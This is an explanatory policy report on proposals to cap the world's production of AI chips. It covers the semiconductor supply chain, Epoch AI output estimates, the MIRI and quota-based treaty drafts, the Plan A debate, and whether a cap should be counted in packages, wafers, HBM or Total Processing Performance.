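# Capping the world's production of AI chips

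## What would a cap on AI chip production limit?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known kinds. A production cap would limit the quantity of these chips that the world's factories may make in a year. Governments could set the limit as a number of chips or as an amount of computing power, and they would have to divide it into quotas for particular countries, firms or factories. No such cap exists. Its proponents mostly fear catastrophe from the most advanced AI systems, and they see chips as an input to AI that governments could realistically restrict.

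A production cap differs from other policies that work through chips. Export controls restrict who may buy chips or the tools for making them. Since October 2022, for example, the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, without limiting how many Nvidia may sell at home. Ownership limits restrict how many chips one company or state may hold. Limits on training runs restrict how much computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use on a single model. A production cap alone would do none of these things, so one company could buy the whole year's output and use it on one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It lists production caps separately from export controls and chip registries, and marks them as part of only two of the eight proposals.

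### From design file to server

A chip starts as a set of design files that describe its physical layout. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. By the end of 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer, accounted for roughly half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (November 2026) from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public data on AI hardware. Google shipped the second-largest volume. Amazon, AMD and Huawei have smaller shares, with Huawei at about 6% of the chips of 2025.

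Most chip designers own no factories. They send their designs, sometimes through another firm, to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes this process for Google's TPU. Google designs the architecture, Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the order, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chip. Nearly all the other designers' orders also go to TSMC, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. Huawei is the exception, because American controls have pushed it into a separate manufacturing chain. Most of TSMC's factories, or fabs, are in Taiwan, and it is investing heavily in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

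The fab works on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are typically 300 mm across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, are the largest wafer suppliers. Each wafer that enters production is called a wafer start, and engineers usually give a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. The fab builds each chip in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and chemicals then carve the pattern into the material beneath. This cycle repeats dozens of times.

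Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses wavelengths down to 193 nanometres. It can print very fine patterns only if the fab exposes the same layer several times, a method called multi-patterning, which takes longer and makes defects more likely. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can often print such a layer in one exposure. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines, which weigh about 165 tons each.

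A saw then cuts the finished wafer into dies, the individual chips. The fraction that work is the yield. For an AI chip, each of these is a logic die, which does the arithmetic and is useless without a very fast supply of data. That data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes HBM as stacks of specialised DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, beside the logic die in the same package. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judges it was perhaps the tightest constraint on output in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortfall the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of his 25 years in the industry.

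The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into one AI chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a base with far denser wiring than a circuit board can carry. TSMC dominates this step as well, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Testing takes place before and after packaging, because packaging a bad logic die also wastes several good memory stacks. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States are the main makers of the test machines. The packaged chip is then mounted on a board, and contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the boards into servers. Epoch AI estimates that all the components of the AI chips of four large designers, from logic die to final assembly, cost about $53 billion in 2025, excluding networking, cooling and buildings.

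None of the steps before packaging is specific to AI. The same machines can print a phone processor or an AI die by using a different pattern. Nvidia's H100 and several generations of smartphone processor all came from TSMC's five-nanometre family of processes. The phone chip then goes into a small package with ordinary low-power memory, while the AI die, which is several times larger, is packaged next to its HBM. A cap on EUV machines or advanced wafers would therefore limit phones and laptops as well as AI chips, while a cap on finished packages with HBM would fall almost entirely on AI.

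### Current output and installed stock

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. The main public count, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, estimates sales from revenue, prices and analysts' reports for five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of its uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two. To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For example, a million of Google's TPU v7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

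The first two rows below sum the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The third gives total deliveries since 2022, the closest available figure for the installed stock (all working AI chips in existence).

| Period | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | 6.0 million | 3.4 million |
| January to September 2025 | 7.7 million | 9.7 million |
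| All deliveries to the end of 2025 | about 20 million | about 20 million |

The number of chips grew by less than a third between the two periods, while their combined computing power nearly tripled. Nvidia's customers had moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips, each of which is worth about two and a half H100s. A cap in chips and a cap in H100-equivalents would therefore have had very different effects in 2025, even if both had started from the same year's output. (That the two totals in the last row agree is a coincidence. Older chips weaker than the H100 and newer, stronger ones happen to balance.)

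Koopmanschap and Barten give a more exact total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 still uses the count for the end of 2025. The figure in H100-equivalents comes from a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which also found that the stock had tripled during 2025. That implies an output of 13 or 14 million H100-equivalents that year.

Growth has continued since, but more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026) estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the rate was roughly sixfold in 2023. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only the pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If the 2.5-fold rate held through 2026,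 the year's output would pass 30 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips in the world at the start of the year. This is an extrapolation, but the partial figures are consistent with it. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These totals count chips that designers have delivered, including some that don't yet have a data centre with power to run in, and they leave out smaller designers. They also do not subtract chips that have broken or gone out of use, though Epoch AI expects this to matter little while most of the stock is so new. A bigger problem is that peak operations per second is only a rough guide to what a chip can do. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), measured how much work the world's AI chips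 could do in running AI agents, using an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap set in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the difference.

### The case for and against acting at the factory

The argument for a production cap starts from the small number of companies a regulator would have to watch. One company makes the EUV machines, one foundry makes and packages nearly all the advanced logic dies, and three companies make the memory. An EUV machine costs well over a hundred million dollars and cannot be bought in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor every new chip and, in the worst case, to halt production. They also think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and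 complex, but they expect this obstacle to weaken if dangerous AI systems need less computing power in the future.

AI chips are also much easier to count at the factory than after they leave it. The large data centres that Epoch AI has catalogued from permits, company documents and satellite images house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown holders. Smuggling makes counting harder. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power.

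Production is practical to monitor because there are few factories and the chips can be counted, but a government that can follow every new chip into a supervised data centre may see no need to limit the number. Koopmanschap and Barten's own scheme relies on tracking, with a halt to production held in reserve. A supporter of caps could reply that tracking protects the world only while the supervision of data centres works, whereas a cap leaves fewer chips to supervise and fewer that could be diverted if an agreement later collapses.

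One weakness of a cap is that it limits the yearly flow of new chips without reducing the existing stock. If governments had frozen output at the 2025 level, the world's stock would still have grown from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026 to about 33 million by the end of that year and about 47 million a year later, before accounting for retirements. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip was still training frontier models 3.9 years after its release, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. The existing stock is also very unevenly spread, so a cap would initially preserve existing leads. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and the five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

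The other main objection is that the economic cost would be broad. Companies spend close to a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and most of the chips they buy are probably not used by the frontier developers that worry proponents of a cap. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis put OpenAI's holdings at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world's stock. A cap would raise the price of chips both for training the next frontier model and for running a hospital's image-reading software, and the richest developers are best placed to pay. A cap loose enough to spare ordinary users might hardly affect those developers, unless governments also decided who gets the chips.

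A cap's effect on other industries would depend on what it limits. The companies that make HBM also make the memory in phones, cars and game consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of these industries. A cap on finished AI chips could free some of these companies' capacity and bring prices down, but a cap on EUV machines would leave less capacity for everyone.

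## Who has proposed such a cap, and in what terms?

Researchers and campaigners have proposed production caps, but so far no government has. The two most detailed proposals both appeared in the autumn of 2025, and neither includes a specific number of chips. One would let an international council limit output if it saw a need, and the other would give each producing country a quota.

### The MIRI draft agreement

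The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, expects that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Its governance team has drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

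Article VI covers the factories, mostly by tracking what they make. An international technical body would follow every new AI chip from the production of its logic die and memory, through packaging and assembly, to a declared facility. Paragraph 2 halts production at any plant where this is not feasible, until the technical body accepts the arrangements there. Members could normally sell finished chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a country that joined, built up a supply chain and then withdrew could keep making chips for much longer.

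Under paragraph 7, the coalition's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to prevent a rapid breakout, in which a member leaves the agreement and builds superintelligence before anyone can stop it. They should still let owners replace ageing chips and allow "modest expansion for approved applications".

This is a reserve power. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block a limit or hold out for a higher one. The wording does suggest how tight a limit might be. If the world's stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as the growth trend implies, and a chip lasts five years, replacement would take about 10 million a year on average, a third of 2026's likely output. It would take much less in the first few years, because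 most of the stock is new. Unless the "modest expansion" proved generous, paragraph 7 would cut production far below its current level.

Another problem is that the paragraph limits output, although its stated concern is excess production capacity. A fab that runs at a third of its capacity still has all its machines and engineers, and a government that withdrew from the agreement could order it back to full production. The rule on equipment sales restrains capacity more, but it does not cover the machines a country already has.

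Article VIII restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into more powerful or efficient designs. Without such a rule, designers could obey a limit on the number of chips and make each one more powerful, which is roughly how computing power grew in 2025. If the rule held, a cap on the number of chips would come close to a cap on computing power.

A ban on all new AI chips appears only in the commentary on Article VI, as an alternative if governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. Scher and colleagues think a ban would reduce the risk of diversion but also sacrifice the benefits of permitted uses. It would still require inspections to check that fabs were making only other kinds of chip.

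### Quotas for producing countries

In the second proposal, the cap would operate routinely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of controls called a "Compute Pause Button". It proposes production limits to reduce the hardware available for unmonitored training runs and to give regulators time to set up safety tests and other controls. Most of the eight authors are independent researchers, and one works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

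Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip by its density of computing power, its memory bandwidth or its score on a standard benchmark. Producing countries or blocs would then divide quotas among their own manufacturers. They would coordinate the totals through a treaty or a "Chip Producers Alliance", and could adjust them as risks, demand, stockpiles or international tensions changed. Manufacturers would need licences, and each would record its wafer batches in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with the factory's output. Governments could fine a company that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures, revoke its licence, or bar it from public contracts and regulated markets. They could also cut it off from lithography tools and design software, which is probably the most serious penalty, since no advanced fab can do without them.

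Al Ramiah and colleagues also see a role for payments. They cite the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the American government used subsidies and penalties to get farmers to grow less.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' two main models for setting the quotas would lead to very different caps. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs from its forecast of legitimate use. If regulators did the same for AI chips and counted ordinary commercial demand as legitimate, the quota might be as large as the market. OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, restrains output for strategic and economic reasons even when buyers want more. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the choice between these models to governments, although it determines whether the scheme would reduce production at all.

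The producers named as examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. These five could cap nearly all of today's output. However, the Chinese company Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, would have a strong incentive to expand while its competitors limited production.

### Plan A and its critics

The most widely discussed plan of 2026, *AI 2040*, would closely control the supply of chips but not cap it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. *AI 2040* recommends a course, "Plan A", in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

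The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text of Plan A, explains its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the two governments tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers. Auditors in the factories check that every new chip goes to a data centre that both sides can inspect, and investigators find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. The American government pays its citizens a dividend linked to computing power, which grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as chip production soars. The two countries slow AI down with a ceiling on how capable systems may be, which they raise together, and with measures to hold back progress in algorithms, rather than by limiting chip production.

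Plan A allows so many chips because its designers do not expect the agreement to last and want to use the time it provides. In the scenario, millions or billions of AI systems at the level of top human experts spend years working out how to make superintelligence safe, which takes an enormous amount of hardware. The designers also fear that a government could train a dangerous system on the 1.5% of chips that nobody found, though they calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

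In the LessWrong forum's discussion of the Plan A scenario, a staff member of Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the scenario, favoured a variant called "Plan A*". Governments would slow AI by heavily restricting the supply of computing power, while algorithms would continue to improve. The staff member thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This is the closest proposal to a production cap in the Plan A debate, but it is a forum comment that doesn't work out quotas or enforcement.

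Another commenter asked why two governments with so much political will would not simply dismantle the supply chain. They could destroy the fabs, the most advanced EUV machines, the equipment for building those machines and a large share of existing chips, and disperse the engineering teams. The commenter expected that if the agreement later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement. An output cap offers much less of this protection because the factories would still exist.

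The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that secret projects would become more dangerous. A hundred thousand hidden chips matter little in a world full of monitored data centres, but they could give their owner a decisive lead if almost nobody else had any, especially after years of secret work on better algorithms. The commenter answered that most hidden chips would fail after about five years and could not be replaced, and put the chance that spies would discover the project at over 70%. A further reply was that a pause is worth much less if nobody uses advanced AI to do useful work during it.

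The commenter also expected little disruption outside the AI industry, which is hard to believe because phones and laptops depend on the same EUV machines.

### Why most plans prefer tracking

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten count six that would track chip production and seven that would keep a register of where chips are. They don't count Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal among the seven, though it describes a register of owners and locations. They left out papers that introduce only one policy, so a proposal for only a cap would not have been included.

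The main reason for this preference is that there are enough existing chips to exceed any likely limit on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach their prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand would need little more than a day, and the world already has many millions. An agreement of this kind therefore has to supervise existing chips, whether or not production is capped. Supervising new chips as well then takes little extra effort, and a cap adds only a longer breakout time.

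Scher and colleagues do not think that benefit clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips. They also think continued access to chips would give countries a reason to join, since members could make and own them without a hostile response. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking new chips would still work even if dangerous AI came to need far less computing power, because inspectors would follow each chip individually.

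These arguments assume that an agreement is already in force. Before then, every year of growth adds chips that inspectors will later have to find. If they missed 1.5% of the stock, 300,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden out of 20 million, or 750,000 out of 50 million. A cap might therefore be most useful in the years before governments are ready to supervise data centres, but both proposals that include one make it part of a larger monitoring system.

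### Are governments capable of this?

Critics of Plan A doubt that governments could carry out anything so ambitious. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks, and that frightened leaders cannot create it at will. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about military projects. The United States has stronger legal institutions but much less power to command private firms. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the strengths of both. He also cites estimates by the scenario's authors, who individually put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15% and see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

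Plan A may require fewer new institutions than it seems to. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, with no single global regulator.

The commenter who wanted to dismantle the fabs drew a different lesson, which supports a production cap. Governments may be bad at judging whether a research paper contains a dangerous algorithmic improvement, but they have long experience of controlling physical objects such as fabs and EUV machines. The commenter doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Friedman himself accepts that advanced chip production is easier to observe than ordinary software development.

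That answers Friedman's objection about capacity better than the one about bargaining. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken its promise, but it cannot make the state keep accepting a deal that leaves it weaker than its rival. A cap would make this problem worse. Tracking alone lets every country make as many chips as it likes, so long as inspectors can follow them, but a cap would require governments to agree on each country's share, and each share would affect how powerful that country could become.

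### The H200 rule and the politics of 2026

The closest thing to a volume limit in practice is an American export rule that limits China to half the volume of a chip that goes to American customers. The rule is part of a licensing policy from January 2026, when the US government reopened a route for Nvidia to sell China its H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this change, together with growing interest in Congress in restricting China's remote access to chips, sent mixed signals about US goals.

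The rule shows that a government can attach a quantity to a licence for AI chips, but it differs greatly from a production cap. It applies to one destination and does not limit total production. The allowance is also proportional to American sales, so if Nvidia sold a million chips at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Under a production cap, every chip sold to one customer would leave one fewer for the rest.

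Pressure for a slowdown grew during 2026, including inside the AI companies. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with four options for domestic law. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their frontier models. It could make them spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. It could bar them from using their newest models to do AI research, or set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it.

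None of the four options limits the number of chips, and this matters most for the rule on shares of computing power. The two minimums together leave 5% of a company's computing power for making models more capable. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and if a company's holdings also tripled, that 5% would be three times as much computing as before. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, which could compensate for the growth if regulators reacted fast enough.

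The American government has shown no interest in a slowdown. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that the United States must stay ahead of China. That same weekend, Xi Jinping used a summit in New Delhi to promote a China-led network for open-source AI, and the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. American policy is to increase chip production. In early December, Trump broke ground on a large expansion of TSMC's site in Arizona, which *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (The White House, 2026) presented as a step towards American dominance in technology.

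## In what unit should output be counted?

Governments could set a cap in finished packages, logic wafers, total die area, high-bandwidth memory or computing capacity. Whichever unit governments chose, chip designers would try to get as much computing power as possible out of each one permitted. If a cap had fixed the number of packages when Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, Nvidia's two later generations would still have multiplied the computing capacity of a year's output by 4 to 9, depending on the type of arithmetic. If the cap had fixed the number of wafers instead, the increase would have been between 2 and 4.5 times.

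### From wafer to FLOP/s

These figures assume that 80% of the dies on a wafer work. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 of the largest dies that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, each around 800 square millimetres, so 48 of them work. Foundries keep their real yields secret, but the comparison holds as long as the yield is the same for each generation. Nvidia's H100, from the Hopper generation, has one such die per package, and its successors, Blackwell and Rubin, have two.

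The table shows what one wafer yields in each generation, ignoring packaging losses. The H100's specifications come from *H100*, a page on the chip by Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service. Blackwell's come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Rubin's come from Nvidia. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second.

| One wafer, 48 working dies | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
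|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| HBM | 3.8 TB | 4.5 TB | 6.9 TB |
| 16-bit petaFLOP/s | 47 | 60 | 96 |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s | 95 | 120 | 420 |
| 4-bit petaFLOP/s | not supported | 240 | 840 |

A Blackwell package is two and a half times as powerful as an H100, mostly because it contains two dies instead of one. Computing capacity per wafer rose by only 26%. Rubin also has two dies, so its gain over Blackwell is the same per package and per wafer. The next table shows the factor by which computing capacity would have grown under three kinds of fixed cap.

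| What the cap holds fixed | Hopper to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit | Blackwell to Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Wafers or die area | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Gigabytes of HBM | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The 16-bit gains closely follow the number of transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, a Blackwell has 208 billion, according to DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, and a Rubin has 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. All three perform about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second for every billion transistors. Rubin's additional gain of about 2.2 times at 8 bits came from using the transistors differently. Better manufacturing and better design therefore both loosen a cap, and governments would need different rules to restrain them.

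### Packages, wafers, die area and memory

Finished packages are the easiest unit to count, since TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. But a maker would get round a limit on packages by putting more silicon into each one. Nvidia already did this with Blackwell, for commercial reasons. The treaty would also have to say "package" rather than "GPU", because one package can be counted as more than one GPU. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* describes a rack of 144 Rubin GPUs in 72 packages, which Nvidia then called NVL144. By January 2026 Nvidia was calling it NVL72, and Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on AI hardware, found it unclear which name was correct.

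Fabs already record their wafer starts, but a wafer count alone does not show which wafers carry AI dies and which carry phone processors. It also misses improvements in yield. If TSMC raised the yield from 80% to 90%, it could make an eighth more working chips from the same number of wafers. A wafer cap would also push designers towards the finest available process, because each wafer would carry more transistors.

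Governments could instead add up the area of all the working AI dies, which the foundry can calculate from its design files and shipping records. This would account for yield, and nobody would gain by splitting or merging dies. But area doesn't account for transistor density, and designers could free space on the AI die by moving supporting circuits to a separate die made with an older process, or by removing functions that AI customers rarely use. In the B300, an update of Blackwell, Nvidia cut the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulation from 37 teraFLOP/s to 1.2, according to Lockwood. Its 4-bit speed rose from 9 petaFLOP/s to 14.

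HBM did best in the comparison, and only three companies would have to report it. It should be counted in gigabytes rather than stacks, because the capacity of each stack keeps growing. The H100 has five stacks with 80 GB in total, while Rubin has eight with 288 GB, so the average stack went from 16 GB to 36 GB. The main weakness of counting HBM is that some AI chips use other memory. Nvidia's Groq 3, an accelerator for running models, has about 500 MB of memory on the logic die, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. Nvidia has also announced a version of Rubin with 128 GB of GDDR7, the type of memory in gaming cards. A tight HBM cap would encourage more designs like these.

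Memory makers might also develop something that works like HBM and sell it under another name. American export rules anticipate this by defining HBM through its performance. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the definition covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package, whether or not it meets the industry's HBM standard. (The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

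### Why FLOP/s is ambiguous

Computing capacity is closest to what supporters of a cap want to limit. A regulator would measure it by multiplying the number of packages of each chip model by that model's rated speed, but a chip has several rated speeds.

One reason is numerical precision. AI chips can work with numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they need smaller circuits and less data movement, so the chip can process more of them per second. On Blackwell, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, from 2.5 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits to 5 at 8 bits and 10 at 4 bits. Rubin reaches 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A cap measured only in 16-bit operations would leave out more than half of the improvement in 8-bit speed from Blackwell to Rubin.

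Manufacturers also often quote speeds "with sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the developer has arranged the zeros in a regular pattern, and the advertised figure assumes that every calculation benefits. This doubles the H100's advertised 8-bit speed from 1,979 teraFLOP/s to 3,958. The practice can distort comparisons between generations. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that Rubin was five times as fast as Blackwell at running models. That ratio compares Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s, which Nvidia now labels as a sparse figure, with Blackwell's dense figure of 10. If dense figures are used for both, the ratio is 3.5.

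Peak speed also doesn't measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can supply the processor with data. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. The difference matters most when running large models, because the processor often has to wait for data. Bandwidth figures need checking too, because they can change before a chip ships. Tom's Hardware gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second in January 2026, but Nvidia's specification page now lists 19.2.

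Real workloads achieve only a fraction of peak performance, called the utilisation. Scher and colleagues use 50% for training, which they call realistic but optimistic. Utilisation depends on software and networks that customers set up after buying the chips, so a factory cap cannot control it. Better software could make every chip under the cap more productive.

### Total Processing Performance

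American officials had to settle some of these questions for their export controls. Their measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters add the results for all the processing units on the chip. They must use dense figures and, if the chip supports several precisions, the precision that gives the highest TPP.

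The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Its TPP at 8 bits is almost the same, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits but 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits, and the higher number counts.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, defines an H100-equivalent as 989 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for Hopper and Blackwell, but a Rubin counts as 4.0 H100s by its 16-bit speed and 8.8 by its TPP. A cap of ten million H100-equivalents would therefore allow about 2.5 million Rubins under the first definition and 1.1 million under the second.

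An earlier American unit, Composite Theoretical Performance, went out of date in a similar way. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group found that the unit had not kept up with computer design. Systems built from cheap, widely available processors were classed as specialised high-performance machines. A treaty would need a procedure for revising its unit, and each revision would change how much every producer could make.

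### Designing chips to fit the threshold

Export controls based on TPP also show how chip designers respond to a fixed threshold. The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same computing performance but a data transfer rate of only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the rule were "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

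The Bureau dropped the test of link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with many small ones. The revised rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and sufficiently dense chips with a TPP as low as 1,600. However, it did not cover chips with a density below 3.2 and a TPP under 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It also had 96 GB of HBM and more memory bandwidth than the H100, which made it very good at running models. A designer can lower a chip's density by making the die larger, which adds to the cost of the chip but is not hard to do.

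The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which reopened H200 sales to China, prevents much of this redesign by admitting only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared. The chips must also have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is barely above the 20,800 that Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* reports for AMD's MI325X.

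A production cap could avoid most threshold gaming by counting the total TPP of all the chips made. Under the 2023 rule, lowering a chip's TPP from 2,400 to 2,368 could free it from the controls. Under a cap on total TPP, the same change would reduce the quota that chip uses by just over 1%. The American government already collects similar totals for exports. Its regulations require licence applicants to state the aggregated TPP of each item, according to a copy on CustomsMobile. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued for looking at totals to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He proposed holding China's total computing power to 10% of America's.

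### What counts as an AI chip?

A cap on total TPP still needs a lower limit below which chips don't count, because most new phones and laptops contain a small AI processor. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as integrated circuits designed mainly for AI, and include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose for it. They leave the precise definition to an annex and concede that no "bright line" separates AI chips from the rest. Their limits on data centres avoid this problem because they apply to the capacity of a whole cluster, whatever chips it contains. A cap on production requires someone to decide whether each product counts towards the quota.

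The American rules exempt a chip with a TPP under 4,800 if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. This spares most consumer products, but the exemption depends partly on what the maker says about the chip. It also gives makers another threshold to design under. Nvidia's RTX 4090D, a gaming card for China, has a TPP just under 4,800.

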